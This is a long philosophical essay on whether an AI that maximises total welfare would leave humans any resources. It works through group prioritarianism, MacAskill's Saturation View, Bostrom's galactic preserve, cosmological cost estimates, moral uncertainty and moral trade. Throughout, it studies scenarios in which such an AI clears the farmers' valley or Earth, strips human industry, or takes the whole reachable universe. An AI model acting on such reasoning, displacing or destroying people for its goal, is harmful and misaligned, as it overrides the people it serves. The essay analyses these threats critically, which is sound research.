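The last row of the table is a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling as welfare grows. My example is *W*/(*W* + 10,000), where *W* is total welfare. Leaving the human unit alone now lowers value by only about a ten-millionth of the maximum possible, but the AI still prefers to take it. Bounded views also have trouble with separability. If enough of the universe is already happy, rescuing a whole planet from misery barely increases value.

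Philosophers have also proposed limiting how much the number of people can add to an outcome's value. Tarsney and Thomas describe "variable value" views, which in their simplest form multiply average welfare by a quantity that rises with population towards a limit. These views are close to total utilitarianism for small populations and to the average view for large ones. Hong notes that once there were enough happy digital minds, adding humans would make the outcome worse on such a view, even if they used no resources, because they would lower average welfare.

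### Hong's priority for groups

Prioritarianism gives less weight to extra welfare for somebody who already has a lot, and a bounded view does the same for the world as a whole. Hong does it for groups. If *x*<sub>s</sub> is the share of resources that goes to digital minds and *x*<sub>h</sub> the share that goes to humans, the value of the outcome is

*O* = *g*(*w*<sub>s</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) + *g*(*w*<sub>h</sub>(*x*<sub>h</sub>)).

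Here *w* converts each group's resources into its total welfare, and *g* rises ever more slowly, so the more welfare a group has, the less an extra unit of its welfare adds to the value of the world.

If *g* is the square root and a group that gets nothing counts as zero, the all-human world scores 100 and the all-digital one 3,162.3. Leaving humans one unit of resources raises the score to 3,163.1. The score is highest when humans get about ten units, a thousandth of the total, because at that point an extra unit would add the same amount whichever group received it. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share would fall to about 0.01 per cent, which Hong notes is the share that Shulman and Bostrom guessed.

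The square root is only an illustration. With a natural logarithm, which flattens faster, each side gets half, so humans would have 5,000 units instead of ten, but about half the welfare the AI could have produced would be lost. Hong leaves the choice of curve open, so the theory supports giving humans a share but doesn't settle whether that share should be tiny or enormous.

Hong has reasons unrelated to AI for caring about groups. In one of his cases, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would think it worse to wipe out the bears. Other philosophers might explain this judgement by the value of biodiversity. Hong explains it by fairness to a badly-off group, which lets him hold that only welfare has value.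 He applies the same reasoning to reparations. If one people oppressed another for centuries and the two are now equally well off, an ordinary prioritarian sees no reason to transfer anything, but Hong can argue for a transfer because the oppressed group has had less welfare over its history.

Whether any of this helps the farmers depends on what counts as a group. If humanity is one group, the AI will give the ten human units to whichever people get the most welfare from them, and those are unlikely to be people who refuse machines. If each way of life is a group, the farmers do much better. With the square root, every group gets resources in proportion to its efficiency, so a farming community half as efficient as a city would get half as much. But digital minds could also form communities. With a thousand digital groups instead of one, the human share would drop from ten units to a hundredth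 of a unit.

Hong suggests that a grouping matters if it helps to explain large differences in welfare. The division between humans and super-beneficiaries clearly qualifies. The division between the farmers and the town down the road may not qualify if both live about equally well, and then the theory gives the AI no reason to keep the farms. Hong does not offer a full account of which groups count. He argues that our judgements about which transfers are fair have to guide us, and that they rule out silly groups such as everybody exactly as well off as Bob. That is reasonable advice for a philosopher, but whoever builds the AI would have to decide in advance which groups count or trust the AI to judge.

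Counting groups separately creates another problem. Suppose a group with 1,000 units of welfare is split by slightly oppressing its bald members, who end up with just under 500 units while the rest have 500. The sum of the groups' square roots rises from about 32 to nearly 45, so the oppression would have improved the world. To avoid this, Hong proposes that populations containing different groups cannot be compared. He accepts that splitting a group by oppression then doesn't make the world worse either, and that a world of humans alone can't be compared with one that also contains digital minds. He is content with this because it means there is no reason to create super-beneficiaries.

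On this view, though, if the AI replaced each human with digital minds that belonged to new groups, the result would be neither better nor worse. Hong replies that we can't really do this, since we would have to treat each new group in a completely different way socially. An AI that could design entire societies might be able to do it.

The theory can also favour a few rich people over a multitude of poor ones. Hong imagines a handful of very well-off royals and a mass of people whose lives are barely worth living, so astronomically numerous that together they have more welfare than the royals. If the curve is flat enough, then on this theory it is better to create one more royal with a merely acceptable life than to double the welfare of everyone in the masses. Hong considers a different way of measuring a group's welfare, but he is also prepared to accept the result, since a theory that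 always favoured the masses might require us to give everything to insects.

Separability fails here as well, and this affects the human share. Hong counts a group's past welfare, which is how he can justify reparations. Suppose that earlier humans, or humans in another galaxy, already have more than ten units of welfare in total. With the square root, moving a unit of resources from the digital minds to humans here would then lower the score, so the best division gives humans here nothing. If the 10,000 units are the whole reachable universe, this hardly matters, because ten units of welfare is as much as humans could get from a thousandth of it, far more than humanity has had so far. If they are the resources of one planet, the farmers could lose their land because of the welfare earlier humans had.

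### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, starts from variety instead of fairness. MacAskill compares a world of very different excellent lives with an equally large world of copies of the best one. He thinks the varied world is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply that the world of copies is better. By the first principle, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the best-off person improves it, since nobody loses. By the second, replacing all these people with copies of that person then leaves the world's value unchanged, since the number of people at each level of welfare stays the same.

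MacAskill rejects this conclusion partly because most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He also observes that the first person to reach the South Pole achieved more than the thousandth.

His formula works on an imaginary map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and, more faintly, the spots nearby. For every spot *s*, the AI adds up the welfare that falls there to get an intensity, *I*(*s*). A curve φ then turns intensity into brightness. It rises steeply at first and levels off at 1, so near-copies add less and less. Finally, each spot has a weight *C*(*s*), the most value it can contribute. Treating bad experiences in the same way and subtracting them, the value of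 the world is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*),

where *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience, and μ measures the size of each part of the map.

MacAskill illustrates this with nine squares and the curve φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). In his example, a world of copies scores below 6 however many copies there are, while a varied world can approach 9.

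For simplicity, this scoring of the 10,000 units assumes that each kind of experience lights only its own square and that humans can have all nine kinds. If digital minds can also have all nine, the all-digital world scores 8.99999 and the all-human world scores 8.99. Leaving humans one unit lowers the all-digital score by less than a billionth. But if one of the nine kinds requires a human body, the all-digital world scores just under 8. Giving humans a single unit raises this to almost 8.5 if they spend it on the kind that only they can have. The best division leaves humans nearly 8,000 units, because a fifth of the resources is enough for digital minds to light the other eight squares almost completely.

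That generous result depends on a curve that levels off very early. MacAskill prefers one that stays nearly straight until there are an enormous number of near-copies. If the curve is still nearly straight at 10 million units of welfare, digital minds again produce 1,000 times as much value per unit, and the AI gives humans nothing. Human experience becomes comparatively valuable only after digital minds have nearly exhausted what they can do.

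Moreover, the formula protects variety of experience. MacAskill leans towards treating experiences, not whole lives, as the basic bearers of value. If praying in a cold farmhouse feels unlike anything else, the AI has a reason to ensure that somebody feels it. A digital mind in a simulated farmhouse would do just as well, provided that it could have the experience, and by assumption it would produce far more welfare from the same resources. The AI would keep human farmers only if they could have some kind of experience that machines could not. And because much of the range of possible experiences presumably has nothing to do with human beings, a universe containing every human way of life would still leave out large parts of that range.

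The draft identifies "cheap suffering" as its most serious problem. If bad experiences level off in the same way as good ones, then once there is enough suffering of one kind, more of it makes the world hardly any worse. An AI deciding whether to starve the valley could discount the farmers' hunger because so many people had starved before. MacAskill replies that the effect would appear only with astronomical numbers of nearly identical experiences. Human history probably doesn't contain enough famine for that. He could instead let suffering add up without limit, but then a minuscule chance of a vast amount of suffering could outweigh an almost certain paradise.

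Good lives raise the same difficulty. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's announcement of the view, objects that a deep and happy life would add almost no value if enough similar people lived elsewhere, perhaps on planets we can never observe. MacAskill accepts that a theory that values variety must give up separability, because whether a life adds variety depends on what other lives there are. His view limits the problem, since distant beings affect how much value a life here adds only if their experiences are similar to ours and extremely common. Häberli replies that MacAskill cannot dismiss cases with enormous numbers when he uses such cases himself against total utilitarianism.

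Other critics doubt that variety has any value of its own. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no one benefits from it. *The reified referent*, a forum post that develops his point, imagines two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In the first world both eat a wonderful meal, and in the second, one of them has an equally enjoyable foot massage instead. Nobody is better off in the second world, so it is hard to see whom the variety benefits. MacAskill answers that variety is a feature of the whole pattern of lives and need not benefit any one person. The post partly concedes this, because total utilitarians care about the sum of everyone's happiness even though nobody experiences that sum either.

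I think the objection about sealed rooms is strong if welfare is all that matters. But people who want the valley to survive often mean what MacAskill means, that the world would be poorer without it, whether or not any particular person would be worse off. His formula, however, assigns this value to kinds of experience, which the AI can supply without the valley.

Before an AI could use the formula, somebody would also have to draw the map, which measures how far apart any two experiences are. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for fitting the map to his own and his collaborators' moral intuitions instead of to independent facts, and he says openly that its structure is meant to produce a plausible theory. If the map put the farmers' day of rest close to any other quiet afternoon, the AI could let it disappear with almost no reduction in the total.

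## How much welfare is lost by leaving humans a planet, a star or a galaxy

Some writers would keep the goal of maximising total welfare, and the way the AI counts it, but ask for an exception. The AI would leave a preserve where humans and other Earth life could carry on living, and maximise welfare everywhere else. Because the universe is so large, this seems to reduce total welfare very little.

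In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if people told a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be true. The AI might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, and we would probably all die, because simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to make pleasure. Bostrom proposed keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals, who could build civilisations there that lasted billions of years, while still devoting a hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure. Häggström (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* before attacking it.

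Bostrom said he was inclined to prefer this arrangement. He acknowledged that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, keeping the galaxy is wrong, so anyone who wants to keep it does not put acting rightly above everything else. He thought such a person could still give morality great weight.

Shulman and Bostrom later compared three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. To a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even 0.01 per cent of it would be many orders of magnitude more than everything humans have now. They therefore think it attractive to accept a lower chance of both A and B in return for a higher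 chance of C.

### How big the shares are

Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies are more than anyone could reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the number that we could still affect at about 20 billion, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. That is less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe. Even a beam of light that left Earth today would never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. (Ord warns that these limits may not hold if the expansion of space is not speeding up as the standard model of cosmology predicts.)

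Ships are slower than light, so they would reach fewer galaxies than light could. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that probes launched once and then left to coast could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. These figures are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies.

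The correction makes little difference to Bostrom's proposal because the Milky Way is a tiny part of the whole either way. It is one galaxy in 20 billion on Ord's count and one in 116 million if the AI's probes travel at half the speed of light.

The Milky Way is also far smaller than the share in policy C. On Ord's count, 0.01 per cent of the reachable universe is two million galaxies, and even with probes at half the speed of light it is more than 11,000. If ten billion people divided up the two million galaxies, each would get about a hundred million stars, whereas the Milky Way would give each of them 25. The farmers who refuse to buy a tractor would have no use for either amount. Shulman and Bostrom do not explain why they chose 0.01 per cent, and it may be only an illustration. If the benefit people get from resources levels off as quickly as their 90 per cent figure suggests, a single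 galaxy might satisfy humans nearly as well with a two-millionth of the resources.

The table converts these shares into lives. It follows *Astronomical Waste* in assuming that one star can power 10²⁵ digital minds and in counting one life per mind per century. It also assumes 10²² reachable stars, the middle of Ord's range, and 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way, Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. The last column shows how long a delay in leaving for other galaxies would lose the same share of the reachable universe, at Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year.

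| What humans keep | Share of the reachable universe | Digital lives forgone per century | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and the sunlight that reaches it | 5 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Under a trillionth of a second |
| The Solar System | 10⁻²² | 10²⁵ | 16 millionths of a second |
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | Six weeks |
| 0.01 per cent of the reachable universe | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴³ | 500,000 years |

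Strictly, the welfare of the people in the preserve should be subtracted from the loss. But if the preserve held Bostrom's ten billion biological humans per star, they would replace only one in every million billion of the lives forgone, which is too few to change any figure for the Solar System or anything larger.

The numbers of lives are very uncertain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, which also arrives at about 10²⁵ lives per star, calls its estimate of the computing power a human-like life needs "handwavy" and doubts that it is enough to simulate a synapse faithfully. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* describes Bostrom's estimates as extremely conservative, and notes that they are estimates of how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. The true figures could be much higher. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so Ord considers a civilisation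 that does vastly more computing by saving its energy for more than a trillion years, until the universe is far colder. He treats this only as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether hardware could work reliably in such cold.

The shares are more reliable than the numbers of lives. If Bostrom has overestimated how many minds a star can support, he has presumably done so for every star, so the Milky Way's share stays the same.

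In Bostrom's figures, digital minds far outnumber humans because they would use all the Sun's light, nearly all of which now misses the planets and escapes into space. The minds would not have to be extraordinarily efficient, since the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If it powered 10²⁵ minds, each would get 40 watts, less than half of what a resting human body uses.

Humans could use that light too. If people in the preserve built habitats all around the Sun, or ran themselves as software, they would make up much of the loss. Bostrom thinks the inhabitants of his preserve might develop into "beatific posthuman spirits", and a galaxy full of such spirits might have almost as much welfare as one full of hedonium. The losses in the table are therefore close to the largest possible, which would occur if people in the preserve went on living much as we do now.

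### Earth alone or the whole Solar System

Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Leaving humans the planet and that light would therefore mean 5 × 10¹⁵ fewer digital lives a century. For a world of ten billion people, that is half a million digital lives per person, compared with a million billion per person if humans kept the whole Solar System.

The AI would not need Earth's matter to collect the rest of the sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to do it with Mercury alone. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine rock, throw it into space and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On their assumptions, the machines would dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over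 a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make a layer as heavy as a half-millimetre sheet of iron, which they think is more than enough.

Nobody today can build self-replicating machines that would do this. Armstrong and Sandberg claim only that known physics allows it and that future engineers could plausibly manage it. But an AI capable of displacing humanity might be good enough at engineering to build such machines.

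To spare Earth, the AI would have to preserve its sunlight and keep it from overheating. The farmers pray before dawn, so their way of life depends on the Sun still rising, and the AI's solar collectors would have to leave a gap that moves with Earth to let the light through. If the machines used all the Sun's energy and radiated it as heat evenly in every direction, the heat reaching Earth would be about as strong as sunlight is now. Together with its sunlight, Earth would then receive roughly twice as much energy as today, which would ruin the farmers' hay. The AI would therefore have to direct its heat away from Earth, but this would probably take only a small fraction of the Sun's output, because Earth fills a tiny part of the sky as seen from the Sun.

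An Earth that depended on this gap would also be at the mercy of whatever controlled the collectors. People might want the whole Solar System for that reason alone, although guaranteeing human survival might take far more than one star. The difference between one star and one planet is a negligible share of the reachable universe, but it amounts to 10²⁵ lives a century, which an AI that maximises total welfare would not ignore.

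### The cost of starting late

The AI would begin in the Solar System, so it could use matter here sooner than matter anywhere else. If sparing this matter makes the AI leave later, the delay may reduce total welfare far more than the loss of the matter itself.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year. Even a delay of ten million years would lose only about 0.2 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and one of 50 million years would lose 1 per cent. But an AI that waited one extra year for the sake of the people on Earth would still give up about three galaxies to save part of one planet.

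Waiting also wastes starlight. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives. Ord suggests that the lost starlight may not matter much. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to use that energy would lose little by missing the earlier starlight, but it could not recover the galaxies that the expansion of the universe had put out of reach.

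The delay from sparing humans depends on what the AI has to leave alone. If it must spare only Earth, it can work on Mercury and lose almost no time. The danger would come at the beginning, when the AI's factories and power stations were still on Earth and humans were using electricity it wanted for its first rockets. If taking over all human industry let it leave a year earlier, it would gain three galaxies. It could therefore have a strong reason to strip Earth even though the planet itself was worth almost nothing to it.

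If the AI had to spare the whole Solar System from the start, it would have to build its collectors around another star. The nearest is just over four light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach it. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-ton fission probe at that speed would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in two and a half years, half of which the launcher would waste. The AI might therefore start building about ten years late, assuming that the other star had a planet as convenient for the purpose as Mercury. A ten-year delay to spare one star would lose it some thirty galaxies, which contain trillions of stars.

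Sparing the whole Milky Way from the start would be far worse. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, is about 160,000 light years away. If the AI had to settle there before building anything, it would lose on the order of half a million galaxies during the journey, even though Bostrom's preserve would itself take up only one. It would lose fewer in the direction it was already travelling and more in the opposite direction.

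The AI could avoid nearly all of this loss by launching probes to other galaxies first. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at most six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy they could reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself on arrival. Dust might prevent direct launches from inside the Milky Way, in which case the probes would need a few staging posts outside it. If humans trusted the AI to give the Sun back, they could let it use Mercury for 31 years and the Sun's output for up to six hours. The AI could then leave them the rest of the galaxy with only the losses in the table.

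This arrangement depends on the size of the machines. If each weighed 500 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit, the launches would use all the collectors' energy for about 750 to 11,400 years. Even Earth's share of the light would then be worth a little to the AI, because using it would shorten the launch, though by a few minutes at most.

### Why the rest of the universe does not make the loss smaller

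Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks us to imagine Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except in the Milky Way. The other galaxies will be the same either way, so Häggström argues that they are irrelevant to which choice is right. The Milky Way might hold either 10²⁴ beings thriving for trillions of years or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones for about as long. If happiness is what matters morally, choosing the smaller population would be worse by many orders of magnitude than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. Häggström asks how anyone could do that and still claim to give morality great weight.

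Bostrom would presumably reply that the AI could achieve nearly as much good "in fractional terms" with a preserve for humans as without one. Häggström suspects that this is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

The objection follows from separability, which lets a total utilitarian assess one part of the world without knowing about the rest. Leaving the Milky Way to humans, like sparing the valley, loses the same amount of welfare no matter how much welfare there is elsewhere.

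If the Milky Way were the only galaxy in the universe, humans who kept it would be keeping everything, and nobody would call that a small concession by people devoted to maximising welfare. But the loss of welfare would be the same as if humans kept one galaxy out of 20 billion, so a total utilitarian who condemns keeping the only galaxy must also condemn keeping one of many.

Bostrom relies on the same property in *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that leaving the stars unsettled is an enormous loss under any "aggregative" way of evaluating outcomes, by which he means one that does not count a person's welfare for less because many other people are also happy. Without some such assumption, lives in the ten-billionth galaxy might add very little, so settling it would matter much less. But if those lives count in full, so do the lives the AI could have created in the Milky Way.

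Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve over hedonium everywhere. He doesn't know what he would do if he actually had to choose, and admits that he might give in to the argument from fractions. He objects only to the claim that the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Bostrom's claim is defensible up to a point. Suppose a woman with ten billion pounds gives away all but one million. Most of us would say that she cares a great deal about other people, even if the last million could have saved two hundred lives, because we judge her devotion partly by the fraction of her fortune she gave up. But the size of that fraction makes no difference to the two hundred people she could still have saved, because her gifts went to others.

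We also think of the money as hers. A murderer gets no credit for the people he spares because their lives were never his to give. So whether keeping the Milky Way is more like keeping the last million or like murder depends on whether the galaxy is ours. Total utilitarianism doesn't recognise that kind of ownership, except as a practical arrangement that may raise welfare. Bostrom can appeal to ownership only as something he values besides morality, which his position allows.

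How much partiality a preserve requires depends on its size. On Häggström's numbers, someone who keeps the Milky Way must care more about one being in the preserve than about a billion trillion happier ones, which is hard to reconcile with giving the others' welfare great weight. Bostrom's per-star figures give a ratio of a million billion to one, which is scarcely better. For Earth and its sunlight, the ratio falls to half a million to one. This is still an enormous partiality, but perhaps no greater than that of parents who would not give up their child to save a city. Anyone troubled by Häggström's objection therefore has a reason to ask for a planet instead of a galaxy.

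### When proportions matter

On a bounded view, the more welfare there is in other galaxies, the less the Milky Way could add. Bostrom's fractions are therefore relevant, but they alone would not stop the AI from taking the galaxy.

Proportions also matter to someone who is unsure whether total utilitarianism or an ordinary concern for humanity is correct. Suppose she scores Shulman and Bostrom's three policies from 0 to 1 under each theory. On the utilitarian scale, A gets roughly 0, B gets 1 and C gets 0.9999. On the human scale, A gets 1, B gets 0 and C gets 0.9. If she thinks the theories are equally likely, A and B each average about 0.5, while C averages almost 0.95. She should choose B only if she is more than about 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, and A only if she gives utilitarianism less than about a 9 per cent chance.

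This method works because it measures each theory on its own scale. If she measured both in lives instead, she would have to choose B even if she gave utilitarianism only one chance in a million. Choosing C would forgo 10⁴³ digital lives a century if utilitarianism is true, while choosing B would deprive humans of their share, which is room for about 10²⁸ people at ten billion per star. Even at those odds, the expected loss from choosing C would be far greater.

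Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the answer depends on how one handles moral uncertainty. Under one approach, the AI would spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. Under another, which they find more plausible, it would set aside at least something for existing humans. The second is more attractive partly because it prevents a theory from dominating every decision just because it assigns higher stakes. But philosophers don't agree on how to put rival theories on a common scale, and the 0-to-1 method oddly gives utilitarianism the same influence whether the AI is deciding about one valley or 20 billion galaxies.

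These scores can help only someone who is still deciding what to value. The people who build an AI may be unsure which moral theory is right, and they could take policy C as a reason not to give the AI the sole aim of maximising welfare. An AI that already has that aim uses only the utilitarian scale, so it chooses B, which scores 1, over C, which scores 0.9999.

Even a total utilitarian should pay attention to proportions when a choice affects the whole universe at once. Ord observes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or if it improves the chance of a successful launch or what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy by the same proportion. Such an improvement applies to every galaxy the civilisation reaches, so even a tiny one can make up for the three galaxies lost to the delay. Leaving humans the Milky Way doesn't in itself improve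 anything in the other galaxies, but the AI would gain by doing so if it raised its chance of getting all the others by more than about one in 20 billion.

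## Why a welfare maximiser might still agree to share

A welfare-maximising AI that was certain of its goal and had nobody to bargain with would take the whole reachable universe, because even 99.99 per cent of it would produce less welfare than all of it. But the AI might leave humans a preserve if it doubted that total welfare is all that matters, or if people controlled things it wanted. Doubt could restrain even an all-powerful AI, but only if its designers had told it to act rightly and it was unsure whether total utilitarianism was the correct account of what is right. Strictly speaking, such a machine is not an aggregate-welfare AI. A bargain could appeal to an AI with no doubts, provided that people had something to offer it.

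### An AI that doubts its own theory

Suppose the AI thinks total utilitarianism may be true but also gives some probability to ordinary moral views, on which destroying the people now alive and everything they care about would be terribly wrong. It could treat this moral doubt like any other risk, multiplying an option's score on each theory by the probability that the theory is true and adding up the results. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) calls this sum "expected moral value" and shows that in several choices affecting enough people, the method gives the same answer as the total view or a close relative of it, however unlikely the AI thinks those views are.

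This happens because, on the total view, the stakes rise in proportion to the number of people who might live. On most rival views, only a limited amount is at stake, such as the sacrifice that people now living would have to make. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity can settle 100,000 planets, about one in a million of those in our galaxy. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, living half as well. Settling them requires people now alive to accept a 10 per cent lower quality of life for a century. On the total view, the settlements are worth as much as ten million centuries of life on Earth, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing a tenth of one century. The case for settlement on the total view is therefore 100 million times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view. Anyone who maximises expected moral value should settle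 the planets unless she thinks the total view has less than about a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

The effect is weaker when less is at stake. Greaves and Ord calculate that if people could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the total view would need a probability of about 1 per cent to prevail.

The same method applies to clearing Earth. Leaving humans the planet and its sunlight means roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ fewer digital lives a century, while clearing it means ten billion fewer human ones. If a life has the same value under both theories, the AI should clear Earth unless it gives total utilitarianism less than about one chance in 500,000. If, on the ordinary view, ending every human way of life is a thousand times worse than the loss of the lives alone, the threshold rises to about one in 500, so an AI that was 99 per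 cent sure that clearing Earth was an atrocity could still do it.

We could accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject the method. Greaves and Ord think both reactions are reasonable. They mention a theory on which setting cats on fire for fun is very good, and agree that a minuscule probability that it is true should not determine anyone's decisions. They also discuss Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger claims to have secret powers and promises any finite reward in return for your wallet. Handing it over seems absurd, however large the reward. But it can be sensible to act on a small probability, as people do when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

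Greaves and Ord think that settling space is more like buying insurance. They argue that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and similar views at least a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that settling space goes against only mild preferences, since hardly anybody finds it repugnant. The argument about probability applies equally to clearing Earth, but people's preferences against that are plainly not mild. The farmers therefore have a better reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty than someone who just dislikes paying for spaceships.

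Some confidence in a "critical-level" view could change what replaces the farmers. On such a view, adding a person improves the world only if her welfare exceeds some positive level. Greaves and Ord show that an AI with 40 per cent confidence in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view should act as if it were 50 per cent confident in a view with a fifth of that critical level. If the original level were 0.1, the AI would use 0.02, so it would count adding minds with a welfare of 0.01 as making the world worse and would not fill galaxies with them. But it could still fill galaxies with happier minds, so this would not protect the farmers.

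### Giving each theory a say

The ratio of half a million to one assumes that a happy life has the same value under both theories. Some philosophers think there is no fact about how one theory's units compare with another's. Others adjust the scales so that each theory has equal influence, as the 0-to-1 scores for Shulman and Bostrom's three policies did. Another method gives each theory's scores the same spread across the options. Greaves and Ord find that such methods make it much harder for the total view to dominate, although it still can on some versions.

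Equal influence tends to favour a preserve, but the result depends on which options the AI compares. Suppose it is 51 per cent confident in total utilitarianism and 49 per cent confident in an ordinary human view, and considers only whether to clear the valley. Each theory's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so clearing the valley wins by 0.51 to 0.49. By the same reasoning, the AI would clear the next valley, and eventually the whole planet. But if it decides about the entire reachable universe at once, sparing Earth lowers the utilitarian score by only about 5 × 10⁻³², while clearing Earth removes most of what matters on the human view. The AI would then spare the planet even if it were almost certain of utilitarianism. Considering everything together seems more sensible, but Greaves and Ord point out that "all possible options" is hard to define precisely.

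The AI could instead imagine a negotiation between delegates for each theory. The utilitarian delegate cares little about one planet among so many, and the human delegate cares little about galaxies she will never see, so they can easily agree to leave the planet to humans and the galaxies to the utilitarian. *Stratified Utopia*, an October 2025 essay on the web forum LessWrong, claims that bargains, parliaments and markets between theories all lead to this kind of division, as does maximising expected value when the theories' scales are set to give each one equal influence.

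A simpler method is for the AI to follow whichever moral theory it thinks most likely, but then 51 per cent confidence in utilitarianism is enough for it to take everything. MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject this rule in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* and argue for maximising expected value wherever possible. That is a reasonable correction, but it does not protect the farmers by itself, because the total view can still prevail depending on how the theories' values are scaled against each other.

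An AI's doubts about utilitarianism would protect humans only if its designers also chose a suitable way for it to handle those doubts. If the AI later became practically certain that utilitarianism was true, it would lose even this reason to hold back.

### What people could offer

An AI without moral doubts might still do better by making a deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses that term for trade that people can make because their moral views differ. For example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul is a meat-eater who worries about poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. She would not give that much for the sake of the poor alone, and he would not change his diet for the sake of animals, but both think the deal makes the world better.

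People can trade even when they disagree completely about something. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The AI and a well-armed human government could make a similar deal about their defences. If each planned to use the energy of a star to guard against the other, they could agree to use it for things they wanted instead.

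The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal. Neither will freely accept less, so any agreement has to be better for both. If no option on offer is better for both, they may be able to create one. Ord suggests tossing a coin to decide whose project goes ahead, or compensating whoever gives way.

The farmers may have little to offer the AI in a trade. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that moral trade requires. Victoria has to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and also that he would not have stopped anyway. The second is harder to establish, since even Paul may not know. But the AI could be fairly sure that the farmers would stay in their valley without a deal, since they have no wish to leave and would never launch a probe. It therefore has no reason to give them anything in return for staying. Someone who wants to build a galactic empire has much more to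 offer, because they could agree to give up that plan.

The people who are easiest to satisfy may therefore have the least to bargain with. They would do better if they owned shares in distant galaxies that the AI could not use without their consent, or that they could sell to the magnate. They could then trade these unwanted galaxies for the valley. But somebody would have to enforce those property rights against the AI.

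### Dividing near from far

Two sets of values are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people hold common-sense moral views while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it can conceive of. Bostrom proposes the same division, but here the utilitarians get something in return for giving up the Milky Way.

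Location is only one difference that could make such a deal possible. Some people may want temperate rocky planets while others have no use for planets, and some may want resources sooner than others. Someone willing to take risks might also trade a safer galaxy nearby for a distant one that aliens may already have settled.

*Stratified Utopia* sets out the division between near and far as a bargaining problem. "Mundane" values concern things like raising children, having friends and going to parties, and people can satisfy them on a human scale. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, keep growing with the available resources. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of distant resources. The two sides score an outcome as follows:

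*U*<sub>m</sub> = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

*U*<sub>e</sub> = *x* + 100*y*.

The mundane side therefore puts 100 times as much weight on nearby resources as on distant ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. Without an agreement, each side gets half of everything. The last column of the table changes the example so that both sides put 100 times as much weight on distant resources.

| Division | Exotic score | Mundane score | Mundane score if that side also wants distant galaxies |
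|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near to mundane, far to exotic | 100 | 100 | 1 |
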